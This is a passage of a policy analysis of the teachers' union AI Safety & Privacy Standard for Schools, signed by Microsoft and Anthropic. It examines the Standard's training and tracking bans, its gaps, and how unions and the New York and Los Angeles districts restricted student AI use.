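| 1. No training on school data | Never use student or educator data to train or improve an AI model | Allows some use for safety and security |
| 2. Data minimization | Collect only what the product needs, without tracking behavior, building long-term profiles or recording biometrics | A district can approve exceptions in writing |
| 3. Customer ownership | Never sell the data or use it for advertising, and let districts export and delete it | The company can keep some data for legal or safety reasons |
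| 4. Human oversight | Let people review AI decisions, and offer no companion features | People must have the chance to review, but may not take it |
| 5. Accountability | Obtain outside security certifications and report data breaches within 72 hours | Some certifications can come later |
| 6. Security | Protect the data, restrict staff access and hire outsiders to test defenses every year | Test results can stay confidential |
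| 7. Openness with families | Publish plain-language guides to its products | Families can't enforce this duty |
| 8. Fairness and accessibility | Support students with disabilities and English learners, and fund an independent study | Districts can't enforce the duty to fund the study |
| 9. Control over changes | Give notice of major new features, and let districts turn them off or move their data | Notice can be a web page |
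| 10. Long-term duties | Keep the training and sale bans after the contract ends | The duty to report breaches may end after two years |

The ban on training is the strongest of these. It covers prompts, answers, uploaded files and records of behavior, including data the company collected before it signed. It also covers data with names removed and artificial examples generated from school data. A company can use the data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and hacking, and to improve the specific software that does this. But it must use as little data as possible and can't let what it learns improve its general models. If the Academy asks, a senior officer must confirm each year in writing that the company has complied.

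The human oversight requirement is weaker than the union's summary suggests. The AFT announced that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight," but a company complies if its product allows for "meaningful human review or prior approval." A teacher could still approve thirty AI-suggested grades without reading the essays. The Standard lists uses that educators must avoid, including automated grading without review, automated discipline and automated placement in special education. The Academy must teach educators to avoid these uses, but the list puts no separate duty on Microsoft.

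The companion ban applies at every age, so it is stricter than the May plan's minimum of 16. Companies may not give school users features designed to create emotional dependency, simulate friendship, encourage students to disclose sensitive information or keep them engaged for longer than a task requires. The ban also covers products that aren't sold as companions, such as a homework tutor designed to keep a 17-year-old chatting after she has finished her algebra. Actions with consequences outside the company's own systems, such as an AI sending a message for a student, must be off until a district administrator turns them on.

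The AFT also announced that students "can never be tracked," but a district can approve tracking in writing, and the contract allows location monitoring for a documented safety or operational need. Microsoft obtained an exemption from the second principle's prohibitions for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which give students feedback on public speaking. The exemption is sensible because such software presumably has to analyze a student's voice, and Microsoft promises not to use the data to monitor or profile students. The need for this exemption may also have been one of the product problems that slowed the negotiations.

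The independent study in the eighth principle conflicts with the ten-point plan. Weingarten argued in May that companies should not pay for research on their own products, but the Standard requires them to pay for a study of how well school AI serves different groups of students. The Academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, and the company can't influence or delay what they publish. These are good protections, and the arrangement is probably more practical than waiting for a national research body, but the industry is still paying for the research.

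### What happens to a pupil's essay

Suppose a seventh grader writes about a family fight during a vacation in Maine, and her teacher uploads the essay to an AI feedback tool designed for schools, in a district that has opted in. The company can process the essay to produce feedback and can send the essay to a contractor that meets the same security rules. It can't use the essay to train or test a model, sell it, or show the student ads based on it. The same rules apply if the teacher removes the student's name first.

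If the essay mentions suicide, safety software can flag it, and the company can use the passage to make that software better at recognizing such cases, but not to make its chatbot a better writer.

The tool might also save a note for next time, such as "struggles with spelling." The student must be able to see and delete that note, and to use the tool with memory turned off. A parent can do this for a younger child through the school.

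When the district deletes the essay, the company has up to 180 days to remove it from active systems. Backups also have a 180-day limit, and the contract is unclear about whether the two periods run at the same time. On a help page for *Claude for Teachers*, Anthropic promises to delete its copies within 30 days when a district leaves, unless the law requires otherwise.

If someone steals the essay, the company must tell the district within 72 hours of learning about the breach or having good reason to suspect one. The district would then have to tell the family.

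Some of these duties continue after the district changes supplier. The contract contradicts itself about how long the duty to report breaches lasts, though Sparks described it as permanent. The ninth principle sets the duty for as long as the company has the data, while the tenth sets it for two years or until the data is gone, whichever comes first. If the essay were stolen from a forgotten backup three years later, the company could argue that it didn't have to report the theft.

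### How "iron-clad" it is

Weingarten called the Microsoft agreement "iron-clad." The Standard applies to generative AI "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators. Its biggest gap is that it excludes general-purpose products for work, communication and search, even when schools buy them.

The World Socialist Web Site concludes that this clause excludes Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, "the products schools use every day." The clause doesn't name any products, so that list is the site's own interpretation. It is plausible for ordinary Copilot, but the Standard may cover some features inside these products. Microsoft's exemption for its public-speaking tools suggests the company thought the Standard would otherwise cover them. The public copy of the agreement doesn't settle the question, because it leaves the product name blank in the form for the Academy's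 own use.

If a teacher pastes the essay about Maine into a general-purpose chatbot instead of the school feedback tool, the Standard might not apply. The district's ordinary contract and FERPA would still offer some protection. But teachers can't easily tell which chatbots count as educational products, and the Academy has used Copilot in its teacher training.

The definition also requires an agreement between the school or district and the AI company. That seems to exclude a teacher who opens a personal Claude for Teachers account without her district, though Anthropic promises in its terms not to train on her chats. It also seems to exclude products that other companies build on the AI companies' models. For example, a district that buys MagicSchool AI, which uses Anthropic's models, has its contract with MagicSchool, not Anthropic.

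Another gap concerns "telemetry," technical data about how people use a product, such as how often it crashes or which buttons teachers press. Once a company has removed identifying details, it can use telemetry to "make product improvements." It can't use telemetry to profile students, advertise or train generative models. The contract doesn't expressly forbid using telemetry to train other kinds of AI, such as a program that predicts which features teachers will want.

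Removing names doesn't always make data anonymous. In Sparks's hypothetical example of the Maine vacation, the essay shows signs of dyslexia, and another teacher separately asks the AI for a letter to a child whose parents are divorcing after a trip to Maine. An AI system might identify the child, her disability and her family's troubles by combining these details. Researchers have shown that AI models can often re-identify people in this way, although they haven't tested it on student data.

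The Standard deals with this problem better than Sparks's example suggests. The essay isn't telemetry, so the company can't train on it even with the name removed. Data counts as telemetry only if nobody could "reasonably" use it to identify a student or educator. The weakness is that the company makes that judgment, and what is reasonable will change as AI models get better at identifying people.

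Microsoft also signed before it met every requirement. It had no independent certification of how it manages AI in its education products. It expects to get one by the end of 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year agreement. The agreement allows the delay if the company gives a target date.

The Standard can fairly be called "enforceable" for a district that has opted in and uses a product it covers, though "iron-clad" is an exaggeration. For such a district, it is an improvement over a company's promise on a web page and over FERPA, under which individuals can't sue.

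### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement took effect on November 10, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). Anthropic signed the same September 2026 version of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) as Microsoft. The two companies' copies have the same definitions, opt-in rule, two-year term and opening terms of the training ban, so Anthropic's also excludes general-purpose products. Anthropic's copy is 29 pages long and Microsoft's is 31, which could be partly because Microsoft's includes notes on its own products and certifications.

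The agreements differ most clearly in how districts get the protections. The AFT said the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), while Microsoft's customers have to request the protections. Since both contracts contain the opt-in rule, Anthropic must have made the automatic promise in another term or in its own agreements with schools. Automatic coverage is much better for a small district with no lawyer, which may never learn that it has to ask.

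The agreement was probably easier for Anthropic to offer than for Microsoft. Anthropic's district version of Claude for Teachers was less than three months old, while Microsoft has sold software to schools for decades under many different contracts. Anthropic had also written its school terms while negotiating with the union.

Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, said the company could support teachers only if "teachers, students and school systems trust us." Weingarten said the deal came when there was almost no state or federal regulation. That was less true than it had been in May, because New York's governor had signed the state's chatbot law two weeks earlier.

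### Pupils under 13

The Standard has detailed rules for children whom the May plan would mostly keep away from AI. Companies must let districts apply stricter settings to students under 13 and record which of them have parental consent. If a company only processes data on a district's behalf, as Microsoft says it does, the district must either get any consent required by COPPA, the children's privacy law, or turn the product off for those children. Security tests twice a year instead of once are also "strongly" preferred for systems that serve this age group.

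It is mostly sensible for the union to back both the plan and the Standard, though the two look inconsistent. The plan would let 11- and 12-year-olds in middle school use AI under supervision, and most districts are free to ignore it. If a school gives second graders a chatbot anyway, they need privacy protection more than tenth graders do. The Standard can also help districts carry out the plan, because it requires companies to let districts turn products off by grade, age and use. Mulgrew supports both the Standard and New York City's one-year ban on student use of AI, and he wants trained teachers to review the products before the city considers lifting the ban.

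Claude for Teachers raises the issue less directly because only school staff use it, but a teacher could still upload a kindergartner's reading scores.

Schools may mistake a privacy agreement for proof that a product is suitable for children. The contract calls the Standard "a seal of excellence." An AI tutor could meet all ten principles and still do a third grader's thinking for her, because none of them requires a company to show that its product helps children learn.

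### The critics and the union's answer

Fairplay, the group behind the call for a five-year pause on generative AI in schools, made a similar objection on the day Microsoft's agreement was announced. Its director, Josh Golin, praised the limits on data collection and training but said the deal "elides the most important question of all," whether students should use these products in school. He feared the deal would convince schools that the products were safe and lawmakers that legislation was unnecessary, according to Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026).

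Golin went too far when he said there was "no evidence" that AI products are effective teaching tools for children. The trial with seventh and eighth graders in Sierra Leone is some evidence, though it didn't include younger pupils. His criticism of the contract is stronger. He said it leaves schools to carry out and enforce the terms, which they are "not in a position to do." Besides opting in, districts have to choose how long the company keeps data, collect any consent, decide which features to allow and notice when something goes wrong. A large city can hire people for this, but a district with three schools probably can't. Golin wanted industry-wide rules that attorneys general could enforce and families could sue under.

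Weingarten largely agrees with him about the law, and said in November that she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law." She disagrees about what to do in the meantime. "We can get angrier and angrier, or we can act decisively," she said in the announcement of the Microsoft deal. Her answer to Golin's main question is the May plan, which the AFT mentioned in the same announcement. The union can fairly say it never offered the contract as a complete policy, but a district can still adopt the Standard and ignore the plan.

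The World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the union's leadership on principle, objected that no members voted on the deal or were consulted about it. The AFT's announcement doesn't mention a vote. The site also argued that the rules against using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students place no obligations on Microsoft and make the union "police its own members." That is true of the list of uses the Academy must teach educators to avoid, but Microsoft has its own duties on the same subjects, including the ban on behavioral tracking and the requirement to let people review AI decisions.

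### Whether OpenAI has signed

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Academy, but as of early December 2026 neither it nor the AFT appears to have announced that OpenAI has signed the Standard. Weingarten said in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic signed two months later. The drafters seem to have expected OpenAI to join, since the contract uses an OpenAI service as an example of a system that stores no prompts or answers.

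OpenAI has promoted a different agreement, a data privacy agreement that it offered on August 26 to districts in 16 states, including New York and Texas. It is based on a framework from the Student Data Privacy Consortium. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026), the agreement lets those districts adopt ChatGPT for Teachers without negotiating separately, and California has its own agreement. The product is free for verified educators until June 2028 and is not open to students. OpenAI said it was working with school organizations in 30 states to reach more than 300,000 educators and staff.

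This route has a practical advantage because many districts already use the consortium's framework. But in its announcement, OpenAI promises only not to train on teachers' data "by default," which is weaker than the Standard's outright ban. The announcement also gives the union no role in enforcement. OpenAI may still sign, but it has less reason to hurry if districts will accept ChatGPT for Teachers without the union's terms.

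## What schools, affiliates and union delegates did with the plan

Weingarten could announce the ten-point plan herself, but it needed a convention's approval to become national union policy. More than 3,000 delegates meeting in Washington approved it on July 18, 2026, seven weeks after her speech. By then the union's New York State affiliate had adopted its own version. In September the country's two largest school districts restricted students' use of AI, and the AFT soon presented all these actions as support for its plan.

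### Three resolutions on AI

Three resolutions on AI in schools and workplaces reached the convention, along with one from Ohio nurses about AI in health care. According to the AFT's list of proposals (2026), the three came from the union's executive council, the Washington Teachers' Union and the Illinois Federation of Teachers. The deadline for submissions was June 4, so the council of 46 elected leaders had backed the plan's restrictions within eight days of the speech, if not before it.

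The council put those restrictions into a much longer text on democracy, the environment, jobs and inequality. It committed the union to "oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools," without setting a date, and to promote the Academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative." It also listed many purposes for the tech tax, including public education, retraining, pensions, health care and housing.

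The Washington local directly challenged the company partnerships. It complained, in text printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026), that the national union had developed "too close relationships" with companies that push AI into classrooms through "thinly veiled sales pitches." It thought these ties were damaging the union's credibility and making it harder to demand strict regulation. The local wanted the AFT to call for blocking all AI use until such regulation existed, and to support any member who opted out. It did not ask the union to close the Academy or return the money.

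The Illinois federation took a milder position. It recognized possible benefits from AI, wanted people to keep control of decisions such as grading and discipline, and asked for a working group on automation. It also wanted the union to defend workers who refuse "unnecessary, unsafe or untested" AI systems that an employer adopts without consulting them.

The convention's Labor and the Economy Committee recommended the council's resolution and marked the other two "precluded" by it, so delegates would not vote on them separately. The committee's chair, Shari Obrenski of the Cleveland Teachers Union, also sits on the executive council. This procedure may be routine for overlapping proposals, but it helped the leadership because a delegate who wanted the limits for children without the endorsement of the Academy would have had to amend the council's text or vote against all of it.

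Delegates made one important change to the resolution, adding a promise to fight for workers' right to refuse AI systems and to defend them from retaliation. The wording comes almost verbatim from the Illinois proposal. The committee had recommended the resolution without that promise, so the change probably came from the convention floor. The May plan had set no limits on teachers' use of AI and barely addressed teachers who don't want to use it at all. Protection from discipline would still have to come from a teacher's contract or state law, because a union resolution can't provide it.

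Sparks reported a unanimous vote on a separate early-reading resolution but gave no count for the AI vote. Still, the restrictions are clearly the union's position, not just its president's. The AI vote is much weaker evidence that members support the partnerships, because delegates never voted on those separately.

### Affiliates that opposed the company money

Some affiliates had opposed the money almost from the start. On September 17, 2025, ten weeks after the Academy's launch, representative bodies of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions each passed a resolution opposing the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. The state council of the California Federation of Teachers, an AFT affiliate, did the same on October 4. CFT (2025) called the money "a massive conflict of interest" that undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms.

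The California federation also barred its officers and staff from taking pay from education technology companies or attending events those companies sponsor. They need their executive council's approval to take part in any AFT program that such a company subsidizes, which would include the Academy. The federation asked the AFT to be fully open about its legal and financial agreements with the companies.

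These votes are better evidence of internal pressure than anything in the contracts that locals were negotiating at the time. A state federation and two big-city locals held the votes eight months before the speech. However, they objected to the funding, which the May plan left in place. Even if Weingarten hoped the plan would answer these critics, it did not address their complaint.

The California federation submitted several resolutions to the July convention, including one on due process for college faculty, but neither it nor the Los Angeles local submitted one on AI. They may have thought they would lose, or the May plan may have partly satisfied them. The Washington local's proposal was the only one on the agenda that criticized the partnerships.

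### New York State United Teachers

New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the AFT's state federation, responded to the speech within days. Its 82-member board passed a resolution on the last weekend of May, and its president, Melinda Person, called Weingarten's plan "a vision we are proud to stand behind," NYSUT (2026) announced on May 31. NYSUT's delegates had already acted on AI resolutions before the speech, at their annual assembly on May 2, according to the federation's *RA delegates vote to uphold union values on immigration, education and labor* (2026).

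The board's limits on AI are looser than Weingarten's. The board would bar student-facing AI only through second grade. In grades three through eight, it would bar AI that is "non-educationally based." It would also require an educator to lead and supervise any AI use, at any age. A fourth grader in New York could practice fractions with an AI tutor under the state federation's policy but not under the national union's. The federation, NYSUT, still lists these terms on its campaign page, *Not anti-tech; pro-child*.

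The two are much closer on screens. The state board opposes individual devices and online tests through second grade, with exceptions for documented needs such as translation or special education. It objects only to "one-to-one" use, so a first-grade teacher could still show the class a video. The board also wants every student, at any age, to have the option of taking tests on paper.

### New York City's moratorium

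New York City went further than either union. On September 2, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the school system (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

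The city planned to turn off the generative AI in roughly 38 products and drop any that couldn't work without it, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026). Students with disabilities and English learners can keep the tools they need. Weingarten's sentence on student-facing AI doesn't include this exception.

High school students face limits too. They must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks, but most won't use it in class. At most 50,000 of them can join one of five pilots, in no more than five classes per school. In the pilots, students use Quill, a reading and writing program, for 15 minutes a week and Edia, a math program, for 20. Students in career programs such as computer science can also use some AI tools with a teacher present. The AFT would approve of a tenth-grade history teacher having her class question ChatGPT about the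 Civil War under her supervision, but the city probably wouldn't.

The city's screen rules ban individual devices through second grade. For older children, they only recommend daily limits of 30 minutes in grades three through five and 45 minutes in grades six through eight. Kelly Clancy, the parent campaigner, told Klein that schools could easily ignore the recommendations. She also objected to making high school students "guinea pigs for big tech."

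Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who heads the nonprofit Digital Promise, called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction." He expected children from richer families to learn to use AI at home while poor children fell behind. This objection is stronger against a ban through eighth grade than against the union's ban in elementary school, because a 13-year-old will need these skills much sooner than a seven-year-old. But one year without classroom chatbots is unlikely to put anyone far behind.

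The moratorium expires after the 2026–27 school year unless the city extends it. Samuels said a new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials, experts and "union partners" will study the results and report in April 2027. The city will then have about two months of classes left to decide whether to extend the moratorium.

Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports the moratorium but told Sparks he wants teachers who already have AI training to start reviewing the products "before we ever think about lifting" it. Many of those teachers would presumably come from the Academy, so teachers trained through the union's program could help decide which AI products return to classrooms. The city hasn't made such a review a condition for ending the moratorium. Its current approval process checks privacy and security, and the chancellor has promised to add checks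 on bias and on whether a product helps students learn. Mulgrew's proposal would fill a gap, but some parents may not see teachers as neutral reviewers if AI companies paid for their training.

### Los Angeles bars students of all ages

The second large system was Los Angeles Unified, whose moratorium became public on the same day as New York's, more or less by accident. At the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, senior administrators said that no students could use generative AI on district devices. The board members in the room had not known. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, who had thought older students could still use AI after digital literacy lessons, said, "Breaking news here in the committee."

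The administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a screen-time policy that the board passed unanimously in June. Nick Melvoin, who had sponsored the board's original resolution on screens in April, did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that the board had never authorized it. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to demand a moratorium, learned that one was already in place.

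Teachers can still use AI under both rules, but the Los Angeles rule is stricter than New York's because it covers high school students. It applies only to devices the district owns. The district had no policy yet on students' own phones and laptops, though it can track AI use by students logged in to their school accounts.

### The claim of "a similar framework"

A week later, when it announced the Microsoft agreement, the AFT said that Los Angeles, the New York State federation and New York City had adopted "a similar framework" to Weingarten's. In the same announcement, Weingarten described New York City as "adopting our framework." The table compares the terms.

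| | AFT plan | New York State United Teachers | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | May 27; union policy July 18 | Announced May 31 | September 2 | Screens: April and June; AI: public September 2 |
| Screens | None through grade 2, including online tests | No individual devices through grade 2, including online tests | No individual devices through grade 2, but tests exempt | None through grade 1 |
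| Student-facing AI | None in elementary school | None through grade 2 | No generative AI through grade 8 | No generative AI in any grade on district devices |
| Companion chatbots | None before 16 | None before 16 | None in any grade | No separate rule reported |
| Effect | Union policy | Union policy | Binds schools for one year | Binds district devices this school year |

"Similar" is accurate for screens, where the four differ by a grade or by an exception for tests. It is less accurate for AI, where they set their limits at second grade, the end of elementary school, eighth grade and the end of high school, and the two districts restrict only generative AI.

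The phrase "our framework" is harder to defend. The Los Angeles board ordered its screen limits five weeks before Weingarten's speech. In New York, parents were already rallying in April for a two-year ban on AI. News 12 New York reported that a coalition formed to win a moratorium later met with the chancellor. PoliticsNY's *AI gets a timeout* (2026) described months of pressure from parents, teachers and elected officials. The mayor's announcement quotes 15 people, none of them from the AFT or the UFT, and does not mention Weingarten's plan. One council member called the policy a "testament to parent and community organizing."

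The union may well have helped, since the UFT is influential in New York and some of the teachers who pressed for the moratorium were presumably its members. But the clearest case of influence is the state federation, which praised Weingarten's plan by name and then adopted the weakest limit on AI of the four.

### Contracts and state laws

No AFT local appears to have won a contract since May that keeps student-facing AI out of elementary schools. It may be too early, since teachers' contracts usually last several years. In many places, districts can also refuse to bargain over classroom materials. In its July resolution, the union asks for a legal right to negotiate over the choice and use of AI, which suggests it knows that many locals lack that right.

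State legislatures have moved faster. More than a dozen considered limits on classroom technology in their latest sessions, and seven states passed laws on school devices and digital tools, Klein reported. Most legislatures adjourn by early summer, so Weingarten's plan probably came too late to influence many of those laws.

### The National Education Association and Massachusetts

The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, accepted early on that AI would stay in schools. Its then president, Becky Pringle, called AI "a permanent fixture" in July 2024, when nearly 7,000 delegates approved a policy statement on it, according to the NEA (2024). In September 2025 the union announced a $325,000 grant from Microsoft, which it used for short online courses. Companies pledged about 70 times as much to the AFT's Academy. Daaiyah Bilal, the NEA's senior director of education policy,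 told Gecker that the union had tailored the partnership "very surgically" because it knew what a technology company stood to gain.

The larger National Education Association (NEA) took less money than the AFT but, unlike the AFT, hasn't made a ban on AI in elementary schools its main demand. Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers' Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers* that AI was still among delegates' main concerns at the NEA's July 2026 assembly.

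The Massachusetts Teachers Association, an NEA affiliate with 117,000 members, wants much tougher limits than either national union. It wants public schools and colleges to do without AI "until we fully understand its risks and dangers," though it specifically demands only a moratorium on student-facing generative AI from preschool through 12th grade. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* also rejects "AI literacy," which it calls a "Trojan Horse" for privatization. The AFT's Academy exists largely to teach AI literacy to teachers, so the two unions disagree about that as well as about the age at which students should use chatbots.

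Like the pause that Fairplay's coalition proposed, a ban that lasts until people fully understand AI might never end. But the Massachusetts union has a practical plan for winning one. Its toolkit gives locals sample contract language, a formal demand to bargain, and draft resolutions to propose to their school committees (local school boards). One of the resolutions would impose a moratorium on student-facing AI. A school committee can adopt it without conceding that the union has a right to bargain over teaching materials, which avoids the main legal obstacle the AFT's locals face.

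The toolkit also includes a planning sheet from the Somerville Educators' Union, outside Boston. The local wants an immediate pause on teachers' and students' use of all generative AI and AI agents until it and the district agree on contract terms and student policies. It argues that the district must negotiate over AI, and that its last contract proved the union can bargain over students' learning conditions even where the law doesn't require the district to discuss them.
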